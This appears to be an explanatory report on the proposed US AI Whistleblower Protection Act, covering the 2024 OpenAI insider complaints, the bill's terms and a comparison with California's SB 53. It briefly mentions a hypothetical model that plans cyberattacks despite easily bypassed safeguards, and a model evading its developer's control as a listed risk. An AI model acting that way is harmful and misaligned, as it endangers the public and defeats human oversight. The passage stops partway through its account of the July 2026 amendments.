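# The AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025 and the OpenAI insiders' complaints it answers

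## What OpenAI insiders told the public and Congress in 2024

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill in the US Congress that would bar employers from punishing workers who report certain dangers, breaches of federal law or security lapses involving AI, either to the government or inside the company. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792, with cosponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, in the House. Neither bill has become law.

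Most of the complaints behind the bill concern OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and most of them became public between May and September 2024. In those months, former employees and a former board member told journalists, a financial regulator and the Senate that people inside the company could see risks that outsiders could not, and that contracts and weak legal protection kept them from discussing those risks.

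### The gap in existing law

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Congress has passed protections piece by piece, often after a scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain that under the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, a government employee may report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law. Private-sector workers, including those at AI companies, mostly have protection for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

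Suppose an engineer believes that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and that her employer has cut its testing short to meet a launch date. If no statute requires the tests, she has no violation to report. If the company fires her for raising the danger, she might have no clear claim against it, even if she is right.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement. According to the Vox text quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. OpenAI backed it with a threat to their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

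Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, had refused to sign. According to Time, he had roughly $2 million of equity at stake, about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling it, called this embarrassing, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Gizmodo reported that Vox then obtained internal documents showing that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing such terms. His signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but it makes his claim of ignorance harder to believe. In an April 2025 court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much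 he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

OpenAI reversed its position on 23 May. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and said it would drop the non-disparagement language from its exit papers. It also released former staff from their existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", a condition quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress. By OpenAI's account, nobody lost any equity, including Kokotajlo. Press coverage changed the company's position, as Sayidali and colleagues point out; the law had offered Kokotajlo very little.

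### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter to the AI industry. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, among them Kokotajlo. The other six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

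Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI companies know much about the limits and dangers of their systems, have only weak duties to share this with governments, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They said employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements silenced them. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help, the signatories wrote, "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

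They asked each company for four commitments:

1. The company would neither make nor enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, and would not retaliate for such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit.
2. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could take concerns to those same bodies or to the public, so long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
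4. It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should try the anonymous channel first, once one existed. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go public.

The fourth is the most demanding, since a company that agreed to it would be promising to tolerate some leaks. All four are addressed to companies. The letter contains no request for a statute, although only legislators could fix the problem it describes in existing law.

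According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the signatories had not disclosed much. Kokotajlo's one specific allegation in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also offered the obvious explanation that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. That may well be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the signatories were silenced or had little to report. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record.

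### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

William Saunders, another signatory, had worked at OpenAI for three years before he resigned in February 2024. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reports that he traced the four principles to the company's agreements with its staff and the firing of his colleague Leopold Aschenbrenner. Fortune (2024) wrote in May that OpenAI had reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking information, which was the first public explanation of the firing.

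Aschenbrenner gave his own account in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or research secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with members of the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. When OpenAI dismissed him the following year, he said, he was told that the memo was why he was being dismissed rather than warned again. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment.

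OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. She also rejected his description of OpenAI's security. Both sides agree that he raised security concerns and that the company later dismissed him. They disagree about the motive, which is usually the deciding issue in retaliation cases.

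### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One branch of federal law, securities law, did apply to OpenAI's contracts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has a rule, 21F-17, against agreements that impede people from reporting to it. Sayidali and colleagues note that a company breaks the law merely by imposing such an agreement, even if the agreement never silences anyone.

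Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, and on 1 July 2024 their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to its chairman, Gary Gensler, to press it. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from his firm, summarises the four violations he alleged. He said that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities. He also said that the agreements required employees to keep unlawful terms secret and to waive the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

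Kohn asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract containing a non-disclosure agreement and notify past and present staff of the violations and of their right to report. He also wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for all the improper agreements and order it to correct what he called a culture of secrecy. He thought OpenAI's changes in May did not settle the matter. In 2015 the SEC had penalised the contractor KBR over a restrictive clause even though KBR agreed to rewrite it.

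OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights, Legal Dive reported. The company also said it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC told Business Insider that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists.

The insiders' complaint to the SEC is about contracts, and it is the most legally precise statement they made in 2024. They did not ask the agency to judge whether any OpenAI model was dangerous, because securities law has little bearing on that question.

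### Grassley's letter to Altman

The whistleblowers also gave Kohn's letter to Grassley's office, which passed a copy to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley said at the time that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements "must change". His staff asked the company for records on 19 and 29 July.

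On 1 August he wrote to Altman himself. Grassley (2024) cited the SEC complaint, the Right to Warn letter and two Washington Post articles from July. In one of the articles, employees said that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May. He put three sets of questions, with a deadline of 15 August:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements? If so, he wanted copies.
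- How many requests had it received from employees since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had it allowed each one?
- How many SEC investigations had it faced in the same period, on what basis and with what result?

Any answer above zero to the second question would have confirmed that employees were asking their employer's permission to talk to the government.

Bourgeois responded that the company had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees" in May and that its policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. Altman posted a similar message on X. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Portland Press Herald (2024), Grassley's spokeswoman said OpenAI had not yet provided the documents his staff had requested. Bourgeois said the company "didn't cut corners" in testing GPT-4o, but that the launch had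 been stressful for its teams.

Bourgeois's "all" was too strong, because Kwon had told a group of senators the day before that OpenAI would still enforce the agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other (NDTV, 2024). Kwon was answering a letter of 22 July from four Democrats and an independent, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who had asked how OpenAI would keep its public safety commitments. On 8 August, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024), both Democrats, also wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI prevented workers from voicing their concerns.

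### The Senate hearing of 17 September

On 17 September 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held a hearing called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". Two of the four witnesses, Saunders and Helen Toner, came from OpenAI. Toner, a policy researcher, had sat on the company's board from 2021 until November 2023.

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) made the day's sharpest factual claim, that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He gave no dates and produced no documents, so the claim rests on his word, but he made it under oath and it is consistent with Aschenbrenner's complaint. Toner's testimony did not address model theft.

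Both witnesses described pressure to release products. Saunders wrote that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" and that the leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems, had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She argued that the whole industry faces this pressure because companies need enormous sums from investors and are racing competitors. Nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a model is safe enough, so in some companies the launch date determines how much safety work gets done.

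The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked her for examples, and she gave two, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*. The first was that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. (This looks like a fuller version of the allegation Kokotajlo had made in June.) The second was that OpenAI had launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event, amid internal concerns that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the panel, read out Altman's earlier assurances to the Senate about testing and asked whether they were accurate. She said it was possible to describe the company's activities that way, but she questioned how much testing is enough and who decides.

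Toner and Saunders agreed on whistleblower law. Toner recommended clear legal channels for safety concerns "not covered by existing whistleblower law". Saunders asked for legal protection and a clear point of contact in government, and said during questioning that protection should cover suspected harms or risks to society as well as suspected violations of law. Toner described an employee trying to guess whether a worry about a model is "enough of a financial issue" for the SEC to cover it. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, added that a would-be whistleblower faces a rich company's lawyers alone, with nobody to call for advice. Blumenthal said that failing to build in safety features is perhaps not illegal and so might fall outside a strict reading of whistleblower laws.

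### Which of these events prompted the bill

The background note in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the 2025 press release for the bill from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, mentions only his letter to Altman. That letter cites the SEC complaint and the Right to Warn letter, so both are documented, though indirectly, as part of the bill's history. A later release from Grassley's office mentions the June 2024 statement by "over a dozen" AI employees, but as part of its description of a letter of support from 22 advocacy groups. Grassley has also said, in interview remarks published by his office, that AI whistleblowers came to him, but he did not name them. The original release also quotes Kohn, the lawyer behind the SEC complaint, who welcomed the bill as chairman of the National Whistleblower Center and said it "answers the call" for protection.

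The only evidence connecting the other events to the bill is timing and content. Grassley's office does not cite Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, Aschenbrenner's dismissal or the September hearing. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from the office of Senator Chris Coons, does not mention OpenAI. Coons, the Delaware Democrat who was Grassley's partner on the bill, complained of restrictive agreements at AI companies in general. The hearing could plausibly have influenced the bill, because three of the bill's five original Senate cosponsors, Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar, questioned witnesses there. But Blackburn asked about privacy and autonomous agents, and Klobuchar about journalism and election deepfakes. The senator who raised whistleblowers, Blumenthal, was not an original cosponsor.

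The bill's content matches the insiders' complaints more closely. It covers serious dangers even when no law is broken, as Saunders had asked, and security lapses of the kind he and Aschenbrenner described. But federal law had included protection for reports of a "substantial and specific danger" for decades, and Grassley told Altman that he had been fighting restrictive non-disclosure agreements for more than ten years, so he could have arrived at much of the bill's text without the hearing.

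## What the bill introduced in May 2025 would do

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is only ten widely spaced pages long, and nearly half of them are definitions. Apart from the ban on retaliation, most of the rest explains how a worker can claim compensation from an employer that breaks the ban. The bill contains no safety rules for AI and creates no new agency.

The bill's enforcement clauses follow, almost word for word, a section of the U.S. Code on people who report money laundering. That section relies on a procedure Congress wrote for airline workers in 2000. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation complaints for the Labor Department, has already written rules for the money-laundering cases. Those rules, *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025), are therefore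 a good guide to how an AI case would probably run.

### The workers and employers it covers

The bill would protect a "covered individual", meaning a current or former employee or independent contractor. An employer is any person or company engaged in commerce that pays that individual for work. The definition sets no minimum size and doesn't require the employer to build AI, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic system would be an employer, as OpenAI would. The law firm Fisher Phillips warned employers in its briefing *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) that the bill could cover every employer that uses AI tools.

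California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is much narrower than the bill. According to Gantt's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, many of the California law's protections apply only at companies whose models need very large amounts of computing power, and only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

The federal definition of an employer depends on payment, so the bill would protect an outside tester only against the organisation that pays her. An independent testing organisation could not fire her over a protected report, but if the AI company cut off her access to its model after an awkward finding, she would have no claim against the company. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that such testers may be the first to see a company report its test results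 selectively.

The bill would bar an employer from firing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing a covered individual over a protected report, or from discriminating "in any other manner" in the person's terms of work. The ban would still apply after the person leaves the job.

### The reports it protects

A worker can make a protected disclosure about an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability".

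The definition of an AI violation has two parts. One covers any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. The law doesn't have to be about AI, so a bank employee could report that a lending model breaks federal anti-discrimination rules. Breaches of state law don't count, although Gitau and colleagues note that the states are regulating AI faster than Congress.

The other part of the definition covers dangers that may not involve breaking any law, the gap that the Right to Warn signatories complained about. Under this part, an AI violation is a failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

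*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose own safety tests show that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company is under pressure to keep up with its competitors, so it releases the model with safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and it misdescribes the test results in public. The bill would protect an employee who reported the results to a government agency, even if the company had broken no law.

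The word "specific" limits which reports the bill would protect. Bullock and Arnold expect that reports of highly speculative future harms will probably not qualify. An employee with test results would be in a much stronger position than one with a general fear of where the technology is heading. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that a company's breach of its own safety rules isn't enough by itself either, using OpenAI's hurried testing of GPT-4o as the example. The worker would have to connect the skipped or shortened test to a particular danger.

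An AI security vulnerability is any security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire "emerging" AI technology, by theft or otherwise. The technology counts as emerging if its performance, complexity or autonomy at least matches the state of the art at the time of the lapse. The worker doesn't have to show that anyone stole anything, that the employer broke a law or that the public is in danger. But a lapse in security around a three-year-old model might not count, because it is no longer state of the art.

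Bullock and Arnold read this definition as covering both model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are in effect the model itself) and algorithmic secrets. Weights fit the definition easily, but secrets are less certain because the bill defines emerging technology as an "artificial system", and a document describing a training method isn't obviously a system.

The bill protects a worker who "reasonably believes" that the conduct she reports is an AI violation or an AI security vulnerability, even if she is wrong. In money-laundering cases, OSHA reads this test to require that the worker actually hold the belief and that a reasonable person with the same training and experience could hold it on the same facts. Courts have protected reasonable but mistaken reports under similar laws. The test is harder on experts in one respect. If the worker is a security engineer, a judge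 would ask what other security engineers would have concluded from the same evidence.

The bill also protects only a "lawful act", a phrase it doesn't define. A worker who broke into a colleague's account to collect evidence could lose her protection even if the evidence was good.

### Where a worker may take a report

The bill protects reports to these recipients:

- the appropriate regulatory official, or the Attorney General
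- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- a supervisor
- anyone else working for the employer who, as the worker reasonably believes, has the authority to investigate or stop the misconduct, or to do something else about it

The bill also protects workers who start, testify in or help with an official investigation based on the same information. Workers can choose any of these routes first, so a worker could write to a senator without telling her manager.

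The list is unclear about state agencies and company boards. The money-laundering law refers to a "Federal" regulatory or law enforcement agency, but the bill omits "Federal". A state agency might therefore qualify, although Gitau and colleagues assume that Congress would have to add state regulators. The bill doesn't mention boards, and lawyers could dispute whether an outside director, who has authority over the company, is "working for the employer". That matters for cases like Leopold Aschenbrenner's, because he took his security memo to board members, among others.

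The press and the public are not on the list, and neither are watchdog groups or outside researchers.

### How a claim would proceed

A worker whose employer retaliates can't go straight to court. She must first complain to the Labor Department, under the airline workers' procedure in the U.S. Code's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, at section 42121(b) of title 49. With the details that OSHA has added for money-laundering cases, the steps are:

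1. The worker complains within 90 days of the retaliation. The clock starts when she learns of the employer's decision, or reasonably should have. She can complain orally or in writing.
2. OSHA notifies the employer and anyone else whom the complaint names.
3. The worker makes an initial case that her report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. At this stage it can be enough that the punishment followed soon after the report. If she can't make this case, OSHA must dismiss the complaint.
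4. OSHA has 60 days to investigate and issue findings. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, it issues a preliminary order, which normally gives a dismissed worker her job back immediately.
5. Either side has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers the case afresh. An objection doesn't suspend the order to reinstate her.
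6. The department has 120 days from the end of the hearing to issue a final order. Either side then has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals.

The burdens of proof favour the worker. At the hearing she must show that her report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor, meaning that it affected the employer's decision in some way, even if other factors mattered more. She probably doesn't have to prove that the employer wanted to punish her, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) that whistleblowers need not prove "retaliatory intent" under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has similar wording.

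If she succeeds, the employer can still win, but only with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. OSHA describes this as evidence that makes a claim highly probable or reasonably certain. A company that fired someone for poor work would want records of the poor work from before her report.

If the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, and the worker hasn't caused the delay in bad faith, she may sue in a federal district court, where either side can have a jury. The time limits in steps 4 to 6 add up to 210 days, not counting the hearing itself, so a worker whose case goes to a hearing will often have this choice. She could lose it by waiting, because the Labor Department's position in money-laundering cases is that the right to sue ends once it issues a final decision, even a late one.

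The bill applies the airline statute's burdens of proof to complaints "filed with the Secretary of Labor" but doesn't mention them for lawsuits. A court might well apply them anyway, since the lawsuit continues the same claim, but an employer could argue that the worker should have to meet a harder test in a jury trial.

### The time limits on going to court

The bill's separate time limits for lawsuits are much longer than 90 days. A worker may not sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after she knew, or should have known, the important facts. She may not sue more than ten years after the retaliation under any circumstances.

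The 90-day deadline still applies despite these longer limits. Only someone who has already complained to the Labor Department can go to court, so a worker who waits two years after her dismissal to complain has almost certainly lost her claim. There are narrow exceptions, such as when she complained in time but to the wrong agency. For most people, the longer limits only determine how long they can leave a case with the department before moving it to court.

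The mismatch probably comes from copying earlier laws. The same three limits appear in the Dodd-Frank section of the U.S. Code, which lets securities whistleblowers sue without going to the Labor Department first, so the limits are the actual deadline for suing. Congress later put them into the money-laundering law, which does require a Labor Department complaint, and the AI bill repeats that combination. The companion House bill has the same wording.

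It is also unclear how the six-year and three-year limits interact. Read literally, each limit can block a lawsuit, so the worker must meet both. Gitau and colleagues instead read the bill as allowing whichever period ends later. Suppose an engineer discovers that a manager secretly blacklisted her four years earlier, and she complains to OSHA within 90 days. She would have to sue within six years of the blacklisting under the literal reading, but would have up to seven years under the more generous one.

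The False Claims Act, a law on fraud against the government, has similar limits of six, three and ten years. SCOTUSblog's *Expanding the time for private suits under the False Claims Act* explains that the later date controls there because the statute includes the words "whichever occurs last". The AI bill has no such words, which supports treating six years as the outer limit. But then the ten-year limit would never matter, and courts are reluctant to treat part of a statute as pointless.

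### Remedies, and the ban on waivers

A worker who wins gets her job back with the seniority she would have had. She also gets twice her back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs, expert witness fees and reasonable attorneys' fees. The department or the court can add any other appropriate remedy.

OSHA's practice in money-laundering cases gives more detail on these remedies. Back pay can include bonuses, raises and pension contributions, and damages can include compensation for emotional distress. If relations are too bad for the worker to return, the department can order future pay instead. Interest is generally the federal short-term rate plus three percentage points, compounded daily. Neither the bill nor the OSHA rules mention equity, which is a large part of many AI workers' pay.

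The bill copies the money-laundering law's protection against retaliation but offers no reward for reporting. Under the money-laundering law, a whistleblower whose report leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of the money the government collects. The bill also leaves out that law's rule against officials revealing a whistleblower's identity.

The bill would not fine employers. Everything an employer pays would go to the worker, and only the doubling of back pay clearly goes beyond compensating her for her loss. A worker who brings a frivolous complaint would risk little, since the Labor Department could make her pay at most $1,000 towards the employer's legal fees.

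Under the bill's last clause, no agreement, company policy or condition of employment can waive or alter the worker's rights, and no agreement can force her into arbitration or mediation before she seeks relief. If she has signed a non-disclosure agreement and then reports a danger to a regulator, she can still bring a retaliation claim. But the clause doesn't forbid the company from asking her to sign such an agreement.

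### A worked example

Suppose an engineer at an AI company earns $300,000 a year. On 1 March she tells the head of security that a badly configured server could let an outsider copy the weights of the company's newest model. On 20 March the company dismisses her and cites a reorganisation.

She reported an AI security vulnerability to the head of security, who has the authority to fix it, so the bill protects her. She has until 18 June to complain to OSHA. The company dismissed her 19 days after her report, which helps her show that the report was a contributing factor. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her in the reorganisation anyway. If it planned the cuts in January and her name was already on the list, it may well succeed.

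If it fails and she wins after 12 months out of work, her back pay is $300,000, which the bill doubles to $600,000 before interest. She also gets her job back, her legal fees, and any other damages.

If she had earned $100,000 elsewhere during the year, the award would be smaller, because OSHA takes such earnings into account. The bill doubles the back pay "otherwise owed", which suggests that the department would subtract the $100,000 before doubling and give her $400,000.

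If she tells a journalist about the server on 1 March instead of telling the head of security, the company can dismiss her for the leak without breaching the bill, and she has no remedy under it. The lapse is just as serious and her belief just as reasonable, but a journalist is not a protected recipient.

If she told both, the bill would protect her report to the head of security, but the company could try to prove that it would have fired her for talking to the journalist even if she had not made that report.

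### The bill and the four commitments

The bill fully meets none of the four commitments in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

| What the letter asked for | What the bill provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements that bar risk-related criticism, and no retaliation through vested economic benefits | A contract can't remove the right to claim over a protected disclosure. Companies may still write such agreements, and public criticism has no protection. The ban on post-employment discrimination may cover vested equity, but the text doesn't mention it. | Partly met |
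| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation | Companies have no duty to set up any channel, and the bill has no rule on keeping a worker's identity secret. | Missing |
| A culture of open criticism, with freedom to raise concerns with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation | Reports to regulators have protection, as do reports to managers with power to act. Reports to the board probably do. The public and independent organisations are absent. | Partly met |
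| No retaliation for sharing confidential risk information publicly after other processes have failed | The bill protects no public disclosure, even as a last resort. | Missing |

The bill would give workers more freedom to use official channels than the letter proposed, since the letter made allowances for trade secrets and for trying an anonymous process first. Under the bill, a worker could go straight to Congress or a regulator, and the text makes no exception for reports that contain trade secrets. The bill would also give workers a legal claim instead of a company's promise.

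## How supporters and critics judged the text

Most published commentary on the bill is favourable, and the most detailed criticism comes from advocates who want Congress to pass a stronger version.

### The supporters' case

The National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit advocacy group, endorsed the bill on the day Grassley introduced it. Stephen Kohn, its chairman and the lawyer behind the SEC complaint, objected to companies rushing unsafe technology to market at the expense of national security. He called insiders such as the Right to Warn signatories "the heart and soul of accountability", according to Lee (2025) in *Senator Grassley Introduces Bill to Protect AI Whistleblowers*.

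On 10 June 2025 the Center and 21 other groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican whose Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions is responsible for the bill. They wrote that insiders had consistently been among the first to warn about new technologies, and often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". The signatories listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* include AI policy groups such as Encode AI, labour organisations such as the National Employment Law Project, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, but no AI developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group that also signed, presented the bill as protection for workers who warn federal regulators about AI risks, according to MacKenzie's *Tech Policy, Civil Society Coalition Endorses AI Whistleblower Bill*.

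The National Whistleblower Center (2025) and its allies supported the Act, but in a December 2025 letter they urged the rejection of any measure that would override state AI laws.

Bullock and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, support the bill because it would only require companies to refrain from punishing people who lawfully report problems. Companies wouldn't have to run tests, file forms or delay products. They also note that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to whistleblowers since 2012, which suggests that insiders are useful even in a heavily regulated industry. The comparison is a little generous to the bill, since the SEC pays for good information and the bill offers no payment.

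### Companies and employers' lawyers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have taken no public position on the bill. In June 2025 Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial pushback from industry. They said some libertarian-minded commentators, including Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had reacted favourably to an early version of SB 53, the California bill that became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. That reaction only hints at what they would think of the broader federal bill. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that both companies have updated their whistleblower policies, but this doesn't show that either supports the bill.

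Fisher Phillips set out the clearest objections from the employers' side in a June 2025 briefing. The firm warned that businesses could face complaints about biased algorithms, weak safeguards "or other subjective concerns". It advised clients to preserve emails and Slack messages about AI concerns, train their managers and review their NDA templates, all of which costs money even if nobody sues. It also suggested that industry groups might want to comment on the bill's scope.

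The bill's definitions are loose. The U.S. Senate text defines artificial intelligence to include several kinds of "artificial system", and an artificial system as software that uses machine learning "or other forms of artificial intelligence", which is circular. The text excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, but it also counts machine-learning techniques as AI in their own right, so a lawyer could argue around the exclusion. The breadth burdens employers less than it seems to, because a worker who thinks a hiring tool is unfair is protected only if she reasonably believes that it breaks federal law or that the company is mishandling a serious danger.

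According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a law that protected every disclosure about advanced models would let a company get trade secrets by hiring a competitor's staff. The bill avoids this by protecting only reports made to officials or to certain people inside the company. But a worker could still send details of an unrepaired security flaw to any of the 535 members of Congress, and the bill sets up no secure office to receive such reports. The Institute recommended a formal reporting channel partly for this reason.

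The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. The bill would forbid her employer to fire her for the report, but wouldn't clearly stop it from suing her over the secrets. The employer could even argue that the disclosure wasn't a "lawful act", and if that argument succeeded, the bill wouldn't protect her job either. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to reports that the bill protects.

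### The comparison with California

The negotiations over SB 53 are the best available evidence of what AI companies might want changed in a federal bill. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to a December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. In early September 2025, amendments narrowed the special protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the newspaper that companies had worried about bad publicity and the exposure of trade secrets. The office of state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, acknowledged discussions with the trade group TechNet and technical help from Anthropic, which later supported the law, but would not say who had asked for the changes.

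The law, in force since January 2026, sets a much stricter danger standard than the federal bill. An employee in one of the named roles may report a specific and substantial danger only if it results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough.

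| | SB 53, with existing California law | The federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger that breaks no law | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the largest models | Any current or former employee or independent contractor |
| How serious the danger must be | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident of a listed kind | "Substantial and specific", with no minimum toll |
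| Which breaches of law a worker may report | Federal, state and local (employees only) | Federal only |
| Contracts that prevent reporting | Forbidden for the employees in the first row | Not forbidden, but workers can't sign away their rights under the bill |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required at the largest developers | Not required |
| Forced arbitration | Permitted | Barred |

The Institute for Law & AI criticized an early draft of SB 53 using a hypothetical case in which tests show a model giving would-be terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. The objection still applies to the final law, whose list of weapons includes only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The federal bill would protect an employee who reported that the company was ignoring the test results. Gantt argues that it would also protect someone who reported that chatbots can foster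 emotional attachments and contribute to psychotic episodes. That worker's claim would be harder to win, because showing a specific danger would require evidence about a particular product.

Critics also complain that SB 53 protects few workers. Luskin (2025) notes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law's danger provision excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees in other roles. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known in January 2026 to have used enough computing power for the law to apply.

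The San Francisco Public Press reported that, apart from predicted catastrophes, the law protects workers only after harm has occurred. That seems to be a misreading. The definition of "critical safety incidents", most of which involve actual harm, determines which employees may report a danger, but they may report a danger that has not yet caused harm. California law also lets any employee report a breach of SB 53. A junior OpenAI engineer, for example, can go to a government agency if she reasonably believes that the company is ignoring its published safety framework.

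### The amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues wrote the most thorough critique of the federal bill for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank. They support the bill and judge that it already has most of what a strong law needs, but they propose more than a dozen changes.

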